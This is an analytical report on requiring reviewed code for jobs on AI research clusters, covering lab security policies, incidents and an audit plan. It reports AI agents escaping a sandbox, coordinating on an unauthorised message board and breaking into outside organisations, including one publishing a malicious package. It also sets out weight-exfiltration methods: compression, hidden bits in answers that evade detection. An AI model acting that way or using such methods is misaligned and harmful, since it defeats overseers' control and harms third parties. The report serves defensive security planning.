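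The number of actions is growing as well. InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* reports on a Google security model that authorises individual actions by people and AI agents. Joseph Valente and Michal Zalewski, both formerly at Google, write in the paper that it is no longer enough to assume that whoever requests access is a human acting at human speed. Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva, calls the paper aspirational because Google has not built all the components. Other critics object that the model relies partly on AI for access decisions, which makes them harder to predict and test than fixed rules. A check like BAB avoids this objection because it should always give the same answer for the same job and policy.

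One argument that agents make the rule unworkable is that they would create too many reviews. If each of the 200 hypothetical researchers also ran five agents, and each agent launched 10 changed runs a day, the company would need 12,000 reviews a day. At ten minutes each, that would take 250 full-time reviewers, more than the number of researchers.

Some companies already show signs of this strain. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged code changes per engineer. Ten months later, the company had roughly reached that goal and labelled about 90 per cent of its changes as AI-authored. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes as before. Automated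 tools now reviewed a larger share of changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

The company did not have to undo or repair changes more often than before, which is reassuring about ordinary mistakes but provides little evidence about deliberate attacks. Someone who hid a weight-copying function in a training script would not want it to cause visible problems, and a busy reviewer who approves without comment is the most likely to miss it. The company also gave its developers AI tools without usage limits, so others may not have reached this point yet.

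Reviewing is uneven in AI developers' public code too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with public AI repositories. About 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI use got a formal review from someone other than the author, and this rate held steady. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents explain only part of the difference. The figures exclude internal research code, which may follow different rules.

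Some developers have given up on human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which includes interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, quotes the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others insist that people should keep the final decision to merge, or at least review certain kinds of change.

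The evidence supports the critics' claim that a person cannot meaningfully review every experiment that agents launch. Requiring such review would probably produce thousands of careless approvals. Even a careless approval offers some protection, because an attacker would need a second account to get it. But an overloaded team will be tempted to let agents approve the changes, and that protection disappears if the attacker's account can also control the approving agent.

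The critics' argument is much weaker for jobs that can read model weights, provided there are few such jobs. If most experiments can use small models or public data, a company can do as Google does and run them without review on separate machines, leaving reviewers to check only the rest. But if most need the newest weights, the company has to accept either slower research or unreviewed code with access to its most valuable models.

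## What AI developers require today, and how the rule fares against known incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written about requiring a second person's approval for sensitive work. This approval usually covers the infrastructure that experiments run on or a person's access to model weights. Neither company's main public accounts of its security describe a check that blocks unreviewed experimental code. The companies mostly limit what experimental code can access and monitor what it does, much as Google may do under its exception for machine-learning code.

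### OpenAI reviews infrastructure and contains experiments

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the company protected its research clusters in June of that year, but OpenAI did not promise to keep the measures. The clusters ran on Kubernetes in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Infrastructure engineers needed approval from more than one person to merge code into the deployment branch, the version that goes into use. This resembles Google's review rule but covers the platform, not the experiments researchers run on it.

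OpenAI checked researchers' jobs differently, using Kubernetes admission policies to control each container's privileges and network access. BAB's default policy also tests where the code came from, and OpenAI's post describes no such test. As far as the post shows, a researcher's unreviewed script would start if its container stayed within the privilege and network limits.

OpenAI required several people to approve a researcher's request for access to the storage that held the weights, and the access expired after a set period. Unlike BAB, this limits which people can read the weights rather than which programs can. Nothing in the post suggests that anyone checked the code a researcher ran after getting access. To contain a bad program, OpenAI let jobs contact only approved internet addresses and ran some higher-risk tasks in gVisor, a sandbox for containers.

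OpenAI also wrote that research sometimes makes it vital to allow exceptions "with appropriate compensating controls". It did not name those controls, just as Google did not name its "alternative controls".

In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) listed strict access controls, penetration testing and a bug bounty as protection for its training environments. The most detailed update, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), came on 18 August 2026, a month after OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company. OpenAI said it now required stronger sandboxes for any workload that runs model-written or other untrusted code, and for software that a model's output could compromise. It also added network controls meant to stop a single compromised workload from opening a path to the internet or to other internal networks.

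The other half of the new approach requires automated systems to monitor all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between workloads.

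The August post does not mention code review. OpenAI assumes that its models will write code nobody has read, and tries to confine that code. This is understandable, given how many reviewers it would take to read it. But a sandbox does not restrain a trusted employee who has permission to work outside it, and OpenAI has not said what code such an employee may run.

### Anthropic's two-party control

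In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommended "two-party control" to industry and governments for all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones. Nobody would have permanent access to critical production environments. Anyone who needed access would ask a colleague for it, give a business reason and receive it for a limited time. Anthropic said it was putting these measures in place itself.

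The phrase "all systems" is broad enough to include research clusters. But the control Anthropic described governs people's access, not the programs they start, so it leaves the same gap as OpenAI's approvals.

Anthropic also recommended SLSA, a software security standard. At the time, SLSA covered only builds, so a company could meet its highest level while running code that only its author had read. Anthropic argued that producing and deploying a model is "almost identical" to building and deploying software, but Google found otherwise when it tried to apply SLSA's higher levels to training runs.

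Anthropic's later requirements are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more capable models. In October 2024, Anthropic published the safeguards it planned for the relevant tier, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included mandatory code review, though it specified the review for production. Its May 2025 report on putting ASL-3 into effect lists its security enhancements as limits on outgoing bandwidth, change management, control over the software on staff devices, and two-party authorisation. The bandwidth limit is probably the most useful against unreviewed research code, because it works whatever the code does.

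Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and calls it a voluntary framework. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator thezvi, the policy requires protection against insiders and recommends that the whole industry guard against them up to and including the chief executive. A reviewed-code rule is weak against a chief executive, because both the reviewer and the team notified of an emergency override work for that executive.

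### RAND allows unreviewed code if little can get out

The US research organisation RAND (2024) set out five security levels for protecting model weights, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, eight of them senior security staff at frontier AI companies. The levels are recommendations, and RAND says they are not a standard. But since February 2025, Google DeepMind has recommended security levels based on RAND's in its Frontier Safety Framework, for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities.

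Level 3, the first level meant to withstand insiders, requires at least two people to approve every update to sensitive code, such as the code for the interface through which users reach the weights. Nobody may have a way to bypass this approval. Level 4 also requires at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of a change to that interface, so that an attacker who controls several employees' devices cannot do both overnight. BAB's published design has no such delay, although two stolen accounts are enough to defeat its review. Level 4 also calls for SLSA level 3 for all software.

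RAND does not require review of everything that touches the weights. At level 3 a company can choose among three arrangements:

- **A reviewed interface.** Researchers send inputs to a service that the security team has certified as hard to misuse, and get back only results.
- **Limited output.** Researchers run any code they like on a machine that holds the weights, but only a trickle of data can leave it.
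- **An isolated room.** Researchers run any code and see any output, on computers with no outside connection, and carry no electronic storage in or out.

The last two show that requiring reviewed code is not the only way to protect weights from a malicious researcher. If output is limited, a program that copies weights could run and still get little data out.

The protection then depends on the limit, and RAND's own examples are not quite consistent. It suggests a total of less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights a year, but also a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher, for perhaps 50 accounts. On a one-terabyte model, 50 accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 per cent. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the model's full size, because compressed or partial copies may still work well. On that assumption, one researcher would need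 more than eight years to remove a useful copy, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months. A company should therefore cap the total as well as each person's share.

RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether these limits were extremely useful and compatible with legitimate work, or ineffective and very disruptive. RAND also concedes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, fits none of the three arrangements because it gives full access to the weights.

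RAND's 2024 security levels cover only theft of the weights, so a company could meet them and still let a single employee sabotage a training run. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the methods and know-how behind a model, which are spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads. A review rule can't stop a colleague from passing some of them on in a brief conversation, and it slightly increases the exposure because a second person has to read each piece of secret code. RAND calls the newer framework descriptive, not prescriptive.

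### The draft for level 5

RAND's top security level, SL5, is meant to defend against attacks by the most capable states. In March 2026 a non-profit task force published a first draft of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Contributors came from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations, though they do not necessarily endorse the draft. It recommends a level of security that developers should be able to reach by 2028 or 2029.

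The paper splits an AI developer's network in two. The weights of the most sensitive models sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas where nothing may run unless the company has vetted, tested and signed it. Training, fine-tuning and interpretability work on those weights happen inside the enclaves. Interactive coding is banned there, which rules out notebooks.

Outside the enclaves, the company may run code that has not been through full human review. The main case in the draft is an AI model that designs and runs its own research experiments. The model stays in the enclave, while its experiments run on confined machines with few privileges. This is the clearest published answer to whether the rule should cover experimental code. The rule should cover code that reads the weights directly, and the company should confine the rest.

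Interpretability researchers would bear much of the burden, because their experiments have to read the weights and can't run outside the cluster. They would need a tested and signed program for each new idea.

Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone could combine approved operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that leaks data. They want the company to verify the order in which operations run, or to permit only larger blocks of operations that it has checked as a whole. BAB checks one job at a time, and Google's published design has nothing comparable. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues also treats an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider. It has no measures written specifically for that threat so far, although they expect defences against states to help a good deal.

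| Document | Status | Unreviewed experimental code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2023 | Recommendation that Anthropic said it was implementing | No separate treatment |
| OpenAI, June 2024 | Description | May run, within limits on privileges and network access |
| RAND, 2024 | Recommendation | May run on the weights if output is limited or the network is isolated |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Draft recommendation | May run in confinement, away from the weights |
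| OpenAI, August 2026 | Description of new internal requirements | May run in stronger sandboxes, with monitoring for the more capable models |

It is hard to know from outside how far companies follow any of this. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing RAND's level 2 and moving on to level 3. If she was right, most had not yet completed the level at which RAND first asks for two approvals on sensitive code. Her estimate is informed but personal, and more than a year old. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at these companies falls short of level 5.

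### Changes that nobody approved

The known incidents at AI companies are a poor sample for judging a reviewed-code rule, because companies choose what to disclose and can't disclose thefts they never noticed. None of the best-known cases involves the threat Google built BAB to stop, an insider running their own program to copy protected data. The cases still show which kinds of failure the rule would cover.

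The rule fits the Grok case best. In May 2025, somebody made an unauthorised change to the instructions that xAI gives its chatbot Grok, and the chatbot began raising a political subject in unrelated conversations. xAI said the change had circumvented its review process, so the company had a review rule but nothing that forced every change to follow it. BAB's requirement for submitted configuration is meant to prevent this. If the instructions had been among the settings that BAB checks at launch, a job with the altered text could have started only through an emergency override that alerted two teams.

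The launch check would have missed the change if Grok loads its prompt while running, as many services do. xAI promised additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which is the right remedy however Grok loads it.

The ByteDance case is closer to the AI research clusters this report covers. In 2024 the Chinese company, which owns TikTok, accused an intern of sabotaging training jobs. It said the interference affected a research project and not its commercial models. If the intern had needed a colleague's approval for every change that could affect other people's training runs, sabotage would have been harder to commit and easier to trace.

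But a company that copied Google's machine-learning exemption along with BAB might not have stopped him. A launch check would also miss changes to shared files that training jobs read after launch. For this kind of sabotage, limits on who can write to another team's files would probably have done as much as code review, while burdening researchers far less. A list of measures meant only to prevent theft of weights would include neither.

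### Leaks that involved no unapproved program

Several leaks did not require anyone to run an unapproved program inside the company. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which outsiders irreversibly obtained one of the best models of its time, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. In both cases, people outside the developer had legitimately received copies, and someone passed one on. BAB controls jobs on a company's own clusters, so it cannot protect a copy that has left them.

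Anthropic had some smaller exposures in spring 2026. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft post about a new model, in an unsecured data cache linked to the system that manages Anthropic's website. According to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached that model, Mythos Preview, the next month through access that Anthropic had given a contractor.

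In the contractor case, the service was presumably running the intended code but the wrong people were using it, so a check on code would have passed it. The data cache case is less clear. If somebody had set the cache's permissions by hand, a rule that settings must be reviewed before they take effect could have caught the mistake. But BAB checks jobs on Borg, and a website's content system often runs elsewhere. Spradlin and colleagues' advice to treat a storage bucket's access list as reviewed configuration would have been more useful here than the launch check.

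### What agents did inside approved jobs

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the hardest case for the rule. It happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, on 11–13 July 2026 according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the models escaped a sandbox through a previously unknown flaw, then combined several more flaws to compromise at least one other company's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

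BAB's launch check would probably have approved these jobs, because OpenAI meant to run the evaluation and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the programs hosting the agents were unreviewed. The agents issued the harmful commands after launch. Notebooks pose the same problem, except that a researcher types the commands instead of a model. The sandbox that Google recommends for such programs would not have been enough, because OpenAI used one and the agents escaped it.

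The daily check would not have helped either, since these jobs presumably complied with their policy. OpenAI did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring with 30-minute targets, which directly addresses that delay. Its other remedies are isolation, fewer shared services and fewer standing privileges. CPO Magazine also describes the announced changes as monitoring, alignment and security measures.

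A reviewer who read the evaluation's setup more carefully might have asked why isolated agents could all reach a service where they could leave messages, but this may not have prevented the attack. People usually review one change at a time, and the weakness may have been in how several approved services fitted together. The flaw behind the escape was unknown, so an ordinary review is unlikely to have found it.

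The part of BAB that does bear on agents is the rule that a job gets credentials only after it passes the policy. If an agent's original job had little access, an agent that broke out of its container would still lack credentials for, say, the store of model weights, and it could not get them by starting a new job with its own code. The rule could therefore limit what escaped agents do inside the developer's own network, but it would not have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face, whose systems do not depend on OpenAI's credentials.

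Anthropic's incidents are a mixed case for the rule. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that three of the company's models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. As at OpenAI, the models did the damage, but the breaches started with faulty settings, and BAB's default policy covers settings.

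BAB would have refused the job if someone had typed the wrong settings at launch, but if the settings had been checked in with a colleague's approval, it would have enforced them on every run. The second possibility is plausible because the problem went undetected for months, and a reviewer who sees a network setting in a file may not realise that it leads to the real internet. A test that tries to reach an outside address before each evaluation begins would catch the error in either case.

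Some evaluations also take place outside the developer's control. *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, a Captain Compliance blog post, reports that Anthropic has since imposed security requirements on outside evaluators. A launch check on Anthropic's clusters would not cover a job that a contractor starts elsewhere, so the company would have to write the rule into its contracts.

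Such a rule might have helped the affected organisations more than it would have helped Anthropic. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. A company that runs only software it has imported and vetted would have had a chance to stop the package, whether a person or a model had written it.

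## Designing and checking a reviewed-code rule for a research cluster

A company that wants Google's protection without reviewing every experiment must decide which jobs may run only code that a second person has read. Thiergart and colleagues draw the line at direct access to model weights, but their draft calls for buildings and hardware that a company must plan years ahead. On an ordinary research cluster, a company could make a similar division by finding the identities through which a job could do serious harm, setting a code requirement for each one, and adding other controls wherever nobody reads the code.

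### Step 1: List the privileged identities

An identity belongs on the list if a job running under it can do any of the following:

- **Read raw weights.** The job could copy the model.
- **Write to the main training run.** The job could corrupt the company's next model through the run's code, data or saved progress.
- **Change monitoring.** The job could switch off an alert, delete a log or loosen a launch policy before doing something else.
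- **Reach the internet.** The job could send data out or attack somebody else's systems.

The company should start from the resources, not from the services it already knows about. For weights, it should open the access list of every storage bucket that holds a copy and write down each identity that may read the bucket. Even a forgotten backup job will appear there.

Indirect access counts too. If the evaluation identity can read the weights and runs a script that any researcher can edit, every researcher can indirectly read the weights. The company must either add the researchers' identities to the list or stop them from editing the script. Restricting edits is usually better, because leaving a few such routes open could put the whole cluster on the list.

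A job may also have access that the company didn't mean to allow. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that its models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration inside a third party's test environment. A list based on the intended design would have shown no internet access. The outside-address test would have caught this before an evaluation, and it can run under every identity, including in environments that contractors run. Intended access is also risky. In a separate incident in August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given an Anthropic model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

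If a researcher runs every job under one identity and some of those jobs need the weights, all of them are privileged. The company can instead give each researcher several identities, such as one for small models and public data, one for sending questions to the newest model, and one only for reading that model's weights. Choosing an identity at each launch is a nuisance, but it lets the company review one experiment without reviewing the rest.

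### Step 2: Set a requirement for each identity

Google already uses three levels of strictness for its services, and a research cluster can use the same ones. The identities below are invented:

| Identity | What it can reach | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| main-training | Raw weights and the main training run | Submitted code and settings |
| weight-research | Raw weights | Submitted code and settings |
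| monitoring-admin | Logs, alerts and launch policies | Submitted code and settings |
| agent-tests | A test network that might lead to the internet | Submitted code and network settings for the program that hosts the agents |
| model-questions | The newest model's answers, but not its weights | Auditable code with a retained snapshot |
| scratch | Public data and small models | No check |

Requiring **submitted code** gives the strongest protection, because a thief needs a colleague's approval or control of that colleague's account before the job starts. One review covers repeat launches with the same settings. The company can approve a range for each harmless setting, such as any learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.001, and fix the output path. Ordinary tuning then needs no further review.

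The main drawback is the wait for a reviewer. The requirement also rules out notebooks and programs that load unreviewed scripts. AI tools might shorten the wait for small edits. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes using its model Claude to help review routine changes, especially minor updates to code people have already approved. A person should still decide whether to approve code that can read the weights, for the same reasons that two agents under one account are a poor substitute for a colleague.

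**Auditable code with a retained snapshot** needs no reviewer. The launch tool copies the researcher's files to storage that the researcher cannot edit, builds the program from that copy, and records which job used it. Researchers also get an exact record of each experiment, which helps them repeat it. But keeping a snapshot doesn't block any code from running, and the snapshot contains only what the tool copied. Code that a researcher types into a notebook after launch would be missing unless the notebook server logged it.

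**Skipping the check** suits jobs that can't reach anything sensitive. It is the simplest option and keeps working when the build system is down, but the storage system must automatically refuse any later attempt to give the scratch identity access to a new model. Without snapshots, the company would also have little evidence to investigate if an experiment broke out of its container. Once the launch tool exists, snapshots take researchers very little effort, so it probably makes sense to skip the check only on machines cut off from the rest of the cluster.

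In the invented company with 200 researchers and 2,000 changed runs a day, reviewing every run would take 333 hours a day. If only 3 per cent of the runs need raw weights, reviewers have 60 to read, which takes 10 hours at ten minutes each. The cost rises in proportion to the share:

| Share of runs that need raw weights | Reviews a day | Reviewing time a day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
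| 3 per cent | 60 | 10 hours | Slightly more than 1 |
| 10 per cent | 200 | 33 hours | About 4 |
| 30 per cent | 600 | 100 hours | About 13 |
| 60 per cent | 1,200 | 200 hours | 25 |

The 3 per cent is invented too, but a company can find its own figure by using its storage logs to count the jobs that read weights. Reviewing changes to the main training run, monitoring and network settings would take additional time, though people probably change those less often than experiments. If each researcher also ran five agents, the company would have 12,000 runs a day, and reviewing 3 per cent of them would take 60 hours.

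Ten minutes is a more realistic allowance if reviewers check only whether the program saves or sends anything other than the results it declares. They don't need to judge whether the experiment is good.

### Step 3: Add controls where nobody reads the code

The other 1,940 runs start without review, so the company needs other protection against what they might do. Each control covers a different harm:

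| Control | What it covers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No direct read of weights | An experiment that copies the model's files | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Limits on outbound data | Bulk theft, whoever wrote the code | Theft of small secrets, and sabotage |
| Review after the run | Repeated misuse, and damage the company can still undo | A theft that has already finished |

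The company can keep experiments away from the weights by running the model as a service that takes in text and returns text. This suits research on what a model says or does, but not interpretability research. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the things to protect, because a competitor could train another model on them. The service should therefore limit how much each identity can query it.

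A launch rule also does not stop someone from copying files by hand. In an opinion piece prompted by the leak of a Mistral model, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish suggest that people who need weights should work on locked-down laptops. These laptops have no USB port or printer connection and only display a session on a remote machine, so a person can take away little more than they can read on the screen. They do not restrict which programs the user starts on the remote machine.

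*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists speed limits, quotas and fixed message formats as ways for a company to limit outbound data. It also recommends that a server holding weights send messages only in reply to requests, which would stop a malicious program from opening its own outside connection. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that an attacker who takes over the server's software can't lift it.

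In 2025, Anthropic called its own limits preliminary, but introducing them had already been useful because the company had to find out how data left its systems.

After runs finish, reviewers could read a random 5 per cent of the 1,940 each day. That is 97 runs, which would take about 16 hours. They would have a 5 per cent chance of picking any one malicious run, but a 40 per cent chance of picking at least one of ten. Random review therefore works better against someone who keeps misusing access than against someone who needs it once.

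Software could screen every run and pass the suspicious ones to people. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of 1 January 2027 for keeping central records of all its critical AI development and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems.

Records help only if somebody looks at them. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that the first break-in by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

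### Why a daily check needs an outbound limit

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief can copy them out in about 27 minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, or in about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second.

A check that runs once a day comes, on average, 12 hours after a theft begins. On the faster connection, the thief would finish copying in 27 minutes, more than 11 hours before that check. On the slower one, at least one check would run during the copy. Faster monitoring alone would not solve the problem, because OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem, and an alert that met this target could still come after the faster copy had finished.

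BAB's daily check would not flag an unreviewed job if the policy requires only a snapshot, because the job complies. To notice a theft, the company has to compare how much data each job sent with how much its task required.

Compressing the weights shortens these times a great deal. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief, unlike a company serving customers, does not need the compressed copy to run efficiently. The thief can therefore compress the weights much further, then repair the damage with some extra training. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers reached 16-fold compression and lost only 1.6 per cent on a standard test of knowledge. The repair used a billion tokens (chunks of text), about 0.01 per cent of the original training data. They think 100-fold compression may be possible for larger models,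 but they tested the full process only on small ones.

| Outbound limit | Full copy, 2 TB | 16-fold compression, 125 GB | 100-fold compression, 20 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 1 minute 40 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 2.8 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 12 days | 1.9 days |

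At 100 megabits a second, a thief who compressed the weights 16-fold would probably finish copying them out between two daily checks. A company that set its limit using the full size of the weights would therefore have much less protection than it thought.

Brown and colleagues also estimate a thief's chance of success by assuming a fixed chance of discovery each day. If that chance is 10 per cent, a thief limited to 1 megabit a second would almost certainly be caught before finishing a full copy, which would take 185 days. With 16-fold compression, the thief would succeed about 30 per cent of the time, and with 100-fold compression about 82 per cent. Their model describes an outsider hiding data in a public service's answers, so the percentages are only a rough guide to an insider's chances on a research cluster.

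The company can calculate the traffic limit from the delay it wants. To make a 125-gigabyte copy take 30 days, it must limit total traffic leaving the weight machines to about 4.2 gigabytes a day. With a 10 per cent daily chance of discovery, a thief would then succeed about 4 per cent of the time. Each of the 60 runs that read the weights could send out 70 megabytes a day. That is plenty for scores, charts and text, but often too little for detailed recordings of a model's internal activity, so researchers would have to analyse those on the weight machines and send out only the results.

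As with RAND's quotas, the company should cap the total data leaving the data centre as well as each job's share. If only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out. The paper adds that ordinary text compresses much better than weights generally do, so a company could compress its legitimate traffic and set a tighter limit.

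Thiergart and colleagues recommend the same kind of cap but do not specify its size. They also warn that it works only when the weights are much larger than the results people need to send out. A small model, or research that has to export a lot of data, would need different protection.

No practical limit on output protects small secrets. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a method for detecting hidden data in a server's answers. Some attacks that hide a few hundredths of a bit in each token escaped detection for 250 answers. At 0.03 bits a token, stealing 2 terabytes would take more than 500 trillion tokens, but stealing a 256-bit password or encryption key would take only about 8,500, or a few long answers. The company should keep such secrets where experiments cannot read them.

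### Objections to the rule

Access to the weights tends to grow. A team gets permission to read them for one project, keeps it, and uses it for the next. Each request looks reasonable to the person who approves it, but after two years most research may fall under the strict requirement.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when they modelled a typical AI developer from public documents. Reviewers judge each code change separately, and the documents identify nobody responsible for how access policies drift over time. They identify someone who can widen a model's deployment, but nobody who can narrow it. Companies may have such people without saying so.

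The company can give every permission to read weights an end date and make one person responsible for the total number of permissions, with the power to withdraw them. It can also cap reviews at, say, 100 a day, so that someone has to make a decision when demand grows. Teams could share reviewed tools, such as a program that records a model's internal activity for any text a researcher supplies. If most research needs raw weights, these measures will not be enough, and the company would do better to let unreviewed code run on the weights inside machines that send out very little data, which is one of the arrangements RAND accepts.

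Researchers will probably find ways around the rule if reviews are slow, so the company has to plan for quick ones. Sixty reviews in an eight-hour day is 7.5 an hour, and one reviewer can finish only six, so the queue would grow all day. Two reviewers on duty could keep up, although each would sometimes have nothing to do. Managers may see that idle time as waste, but it keeps the wait short. The launch tool should also take snapshots automatically, so that following the rule is easier than avoiding it.

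Some developers will worry that slowing down will make them fall behind competitors. Reviewing takes little time in the example, because 10 hours is about 0.6 per cent of the 1,600 hours that 200 researchers work in a day. The effect of waiting on productivity is harder to estimate. Volkov and colleagues asked whether working in a secure room would cut an auditor's productivity by 20 per cent, by half or by a factor of ten, and left the question open.

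Anthropic has since built prototypes of highly secure research environments to measure the productivity loss. In October 2026 it reported that it had broadly met its goals for the project, but it gave no productivity figure. That May, it had doubted that fully isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. The prototype environments are much stricter than a launch rule, so even a large productivity loss there would not prove that the rule causes one too.

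The rule would also most slow down interpretability researchers and others who study the newest models for safety problems. That would be a bad tradeoff, so the company should give those teams their own reviewers.

A company that still finds the rule too burdensome could prepare it without enforcing it. The task force behind the draft by Thiergart and colleagues wants companies to be able to switch on the draft's highest security level within six months of deciding to. Similarly, a company could take snapshots and log violations now, then start blocking violations when a model becomes valuable or dangerous enough. The risk is that it starts blocking too late, after a thief has copied the weights.

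The last objection is the hardest to answer. Someone can sabotage research without reading any weights, for example by changing a test so that a dangerous model appears safe. Limits on outbound data don't prevent this. The list in step 1 covers write access to the main training run and the monitoring systems, but an unreviewed experiment can still produce a false result that managers rely on.

The company can require that any result behind an important decision, such as releasing a model, come from a second run using submitted code. Reviewers can start from the snapshot of the original experiment. The same rule can cover data. If an unreviewed job produces training examples, a reviewed job should check them before they enter the main run. That check would catch crude tampering but could miss a careful attack. Thiergart and colleagues say the best available methods for detecting maliciously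 altered data are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

### How to tell whether the rule is in force

A written policy is weak evidence that the company is refusing jobs. An auditor, whether an employee or an outsider, can check five things.

The best starting point is the share of privileged identities in blocking mode. The auditor should rebuild the list of privileged identities from the access lists, because the company's own list may be incomplete. Suppose the security team reports that 38 of 40 identities are blocking, or 95 per cent, but the auditor finds 52 privileged identities. The true share is at most 73 per cent, unless some of the 12 missing identities also block.

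Such gaps can last for months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. Anyone who checked only the traffic the filters covered would have missed the gap.

The auditor next needs the owner, reason, start date and end date of each exception. Ten exceptions granted last month may be part of a normal rollout, but ten that teams have renewed every quarter for three years amount to a second, weaker policy. Even a company that takes security seriously will have some exceptions. Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses, and tracking how quickly it resolves them, among its next steps in 2025.

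The auditor should also count emergency overrides for each privileged identity and check how many match a real outage. A high rate of overrides suggests that people use them to avoid review. A year with no overrides is also worth investigating, because engineers may have found an easier way to avoid it.

Planted jobs give more direct evidence. The auditor writes harmless programs that break the rule, tells as few people as possible, and submits them:

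| Planted job | What should happen |
|---|---|
| An unreviewed program under an identity that can read weights | The launch check refuses it and issues no credentials |
| A reviewed program with an unapproved output path | The launch check refuses it and names the setting |
| A reviewed program that loads an edited script from shared storage | The program rejects the script, or ignores it and uses its own copy |
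| An unreviewed experiment that tries to open a file of weights | The job starts, but the storage system denies the read and raises an alert |
| A program on a weight machine that sends out random data above the limit | The limit holds, and somebody asks what the job is doing |

The last job should use random data so that nothing leaks if the limit fails. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues includes regular tests of this kind and lets each organisation decide how often to run them. The auditor should record whether the software worked and how long people took to respond. An alert that nobody reads for three days would not have stopped any of the compressed thefts at 100 megabits a second.

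The last check is to look for ways around the launch check. The auditor can try the ones that Spradlin and colleagues warn about, such as logging in to a machine directly or sending it a job without going through the scheduler. The auditor may find paths that nobody thought to try by comparing the storage system's log of every read of the weights with the launch system's log of every job that passed the check. Each read should match an approved job, a justified override or a person whose temporary access had not expired, and any read that doesn't came by another route.

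That comparison cannot cover copies of the weights that the company has forgotten or given to partners. The auditor therefore has to search for stray copies and ask what rules the partners follow. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent security controls, including code review by more than one person.

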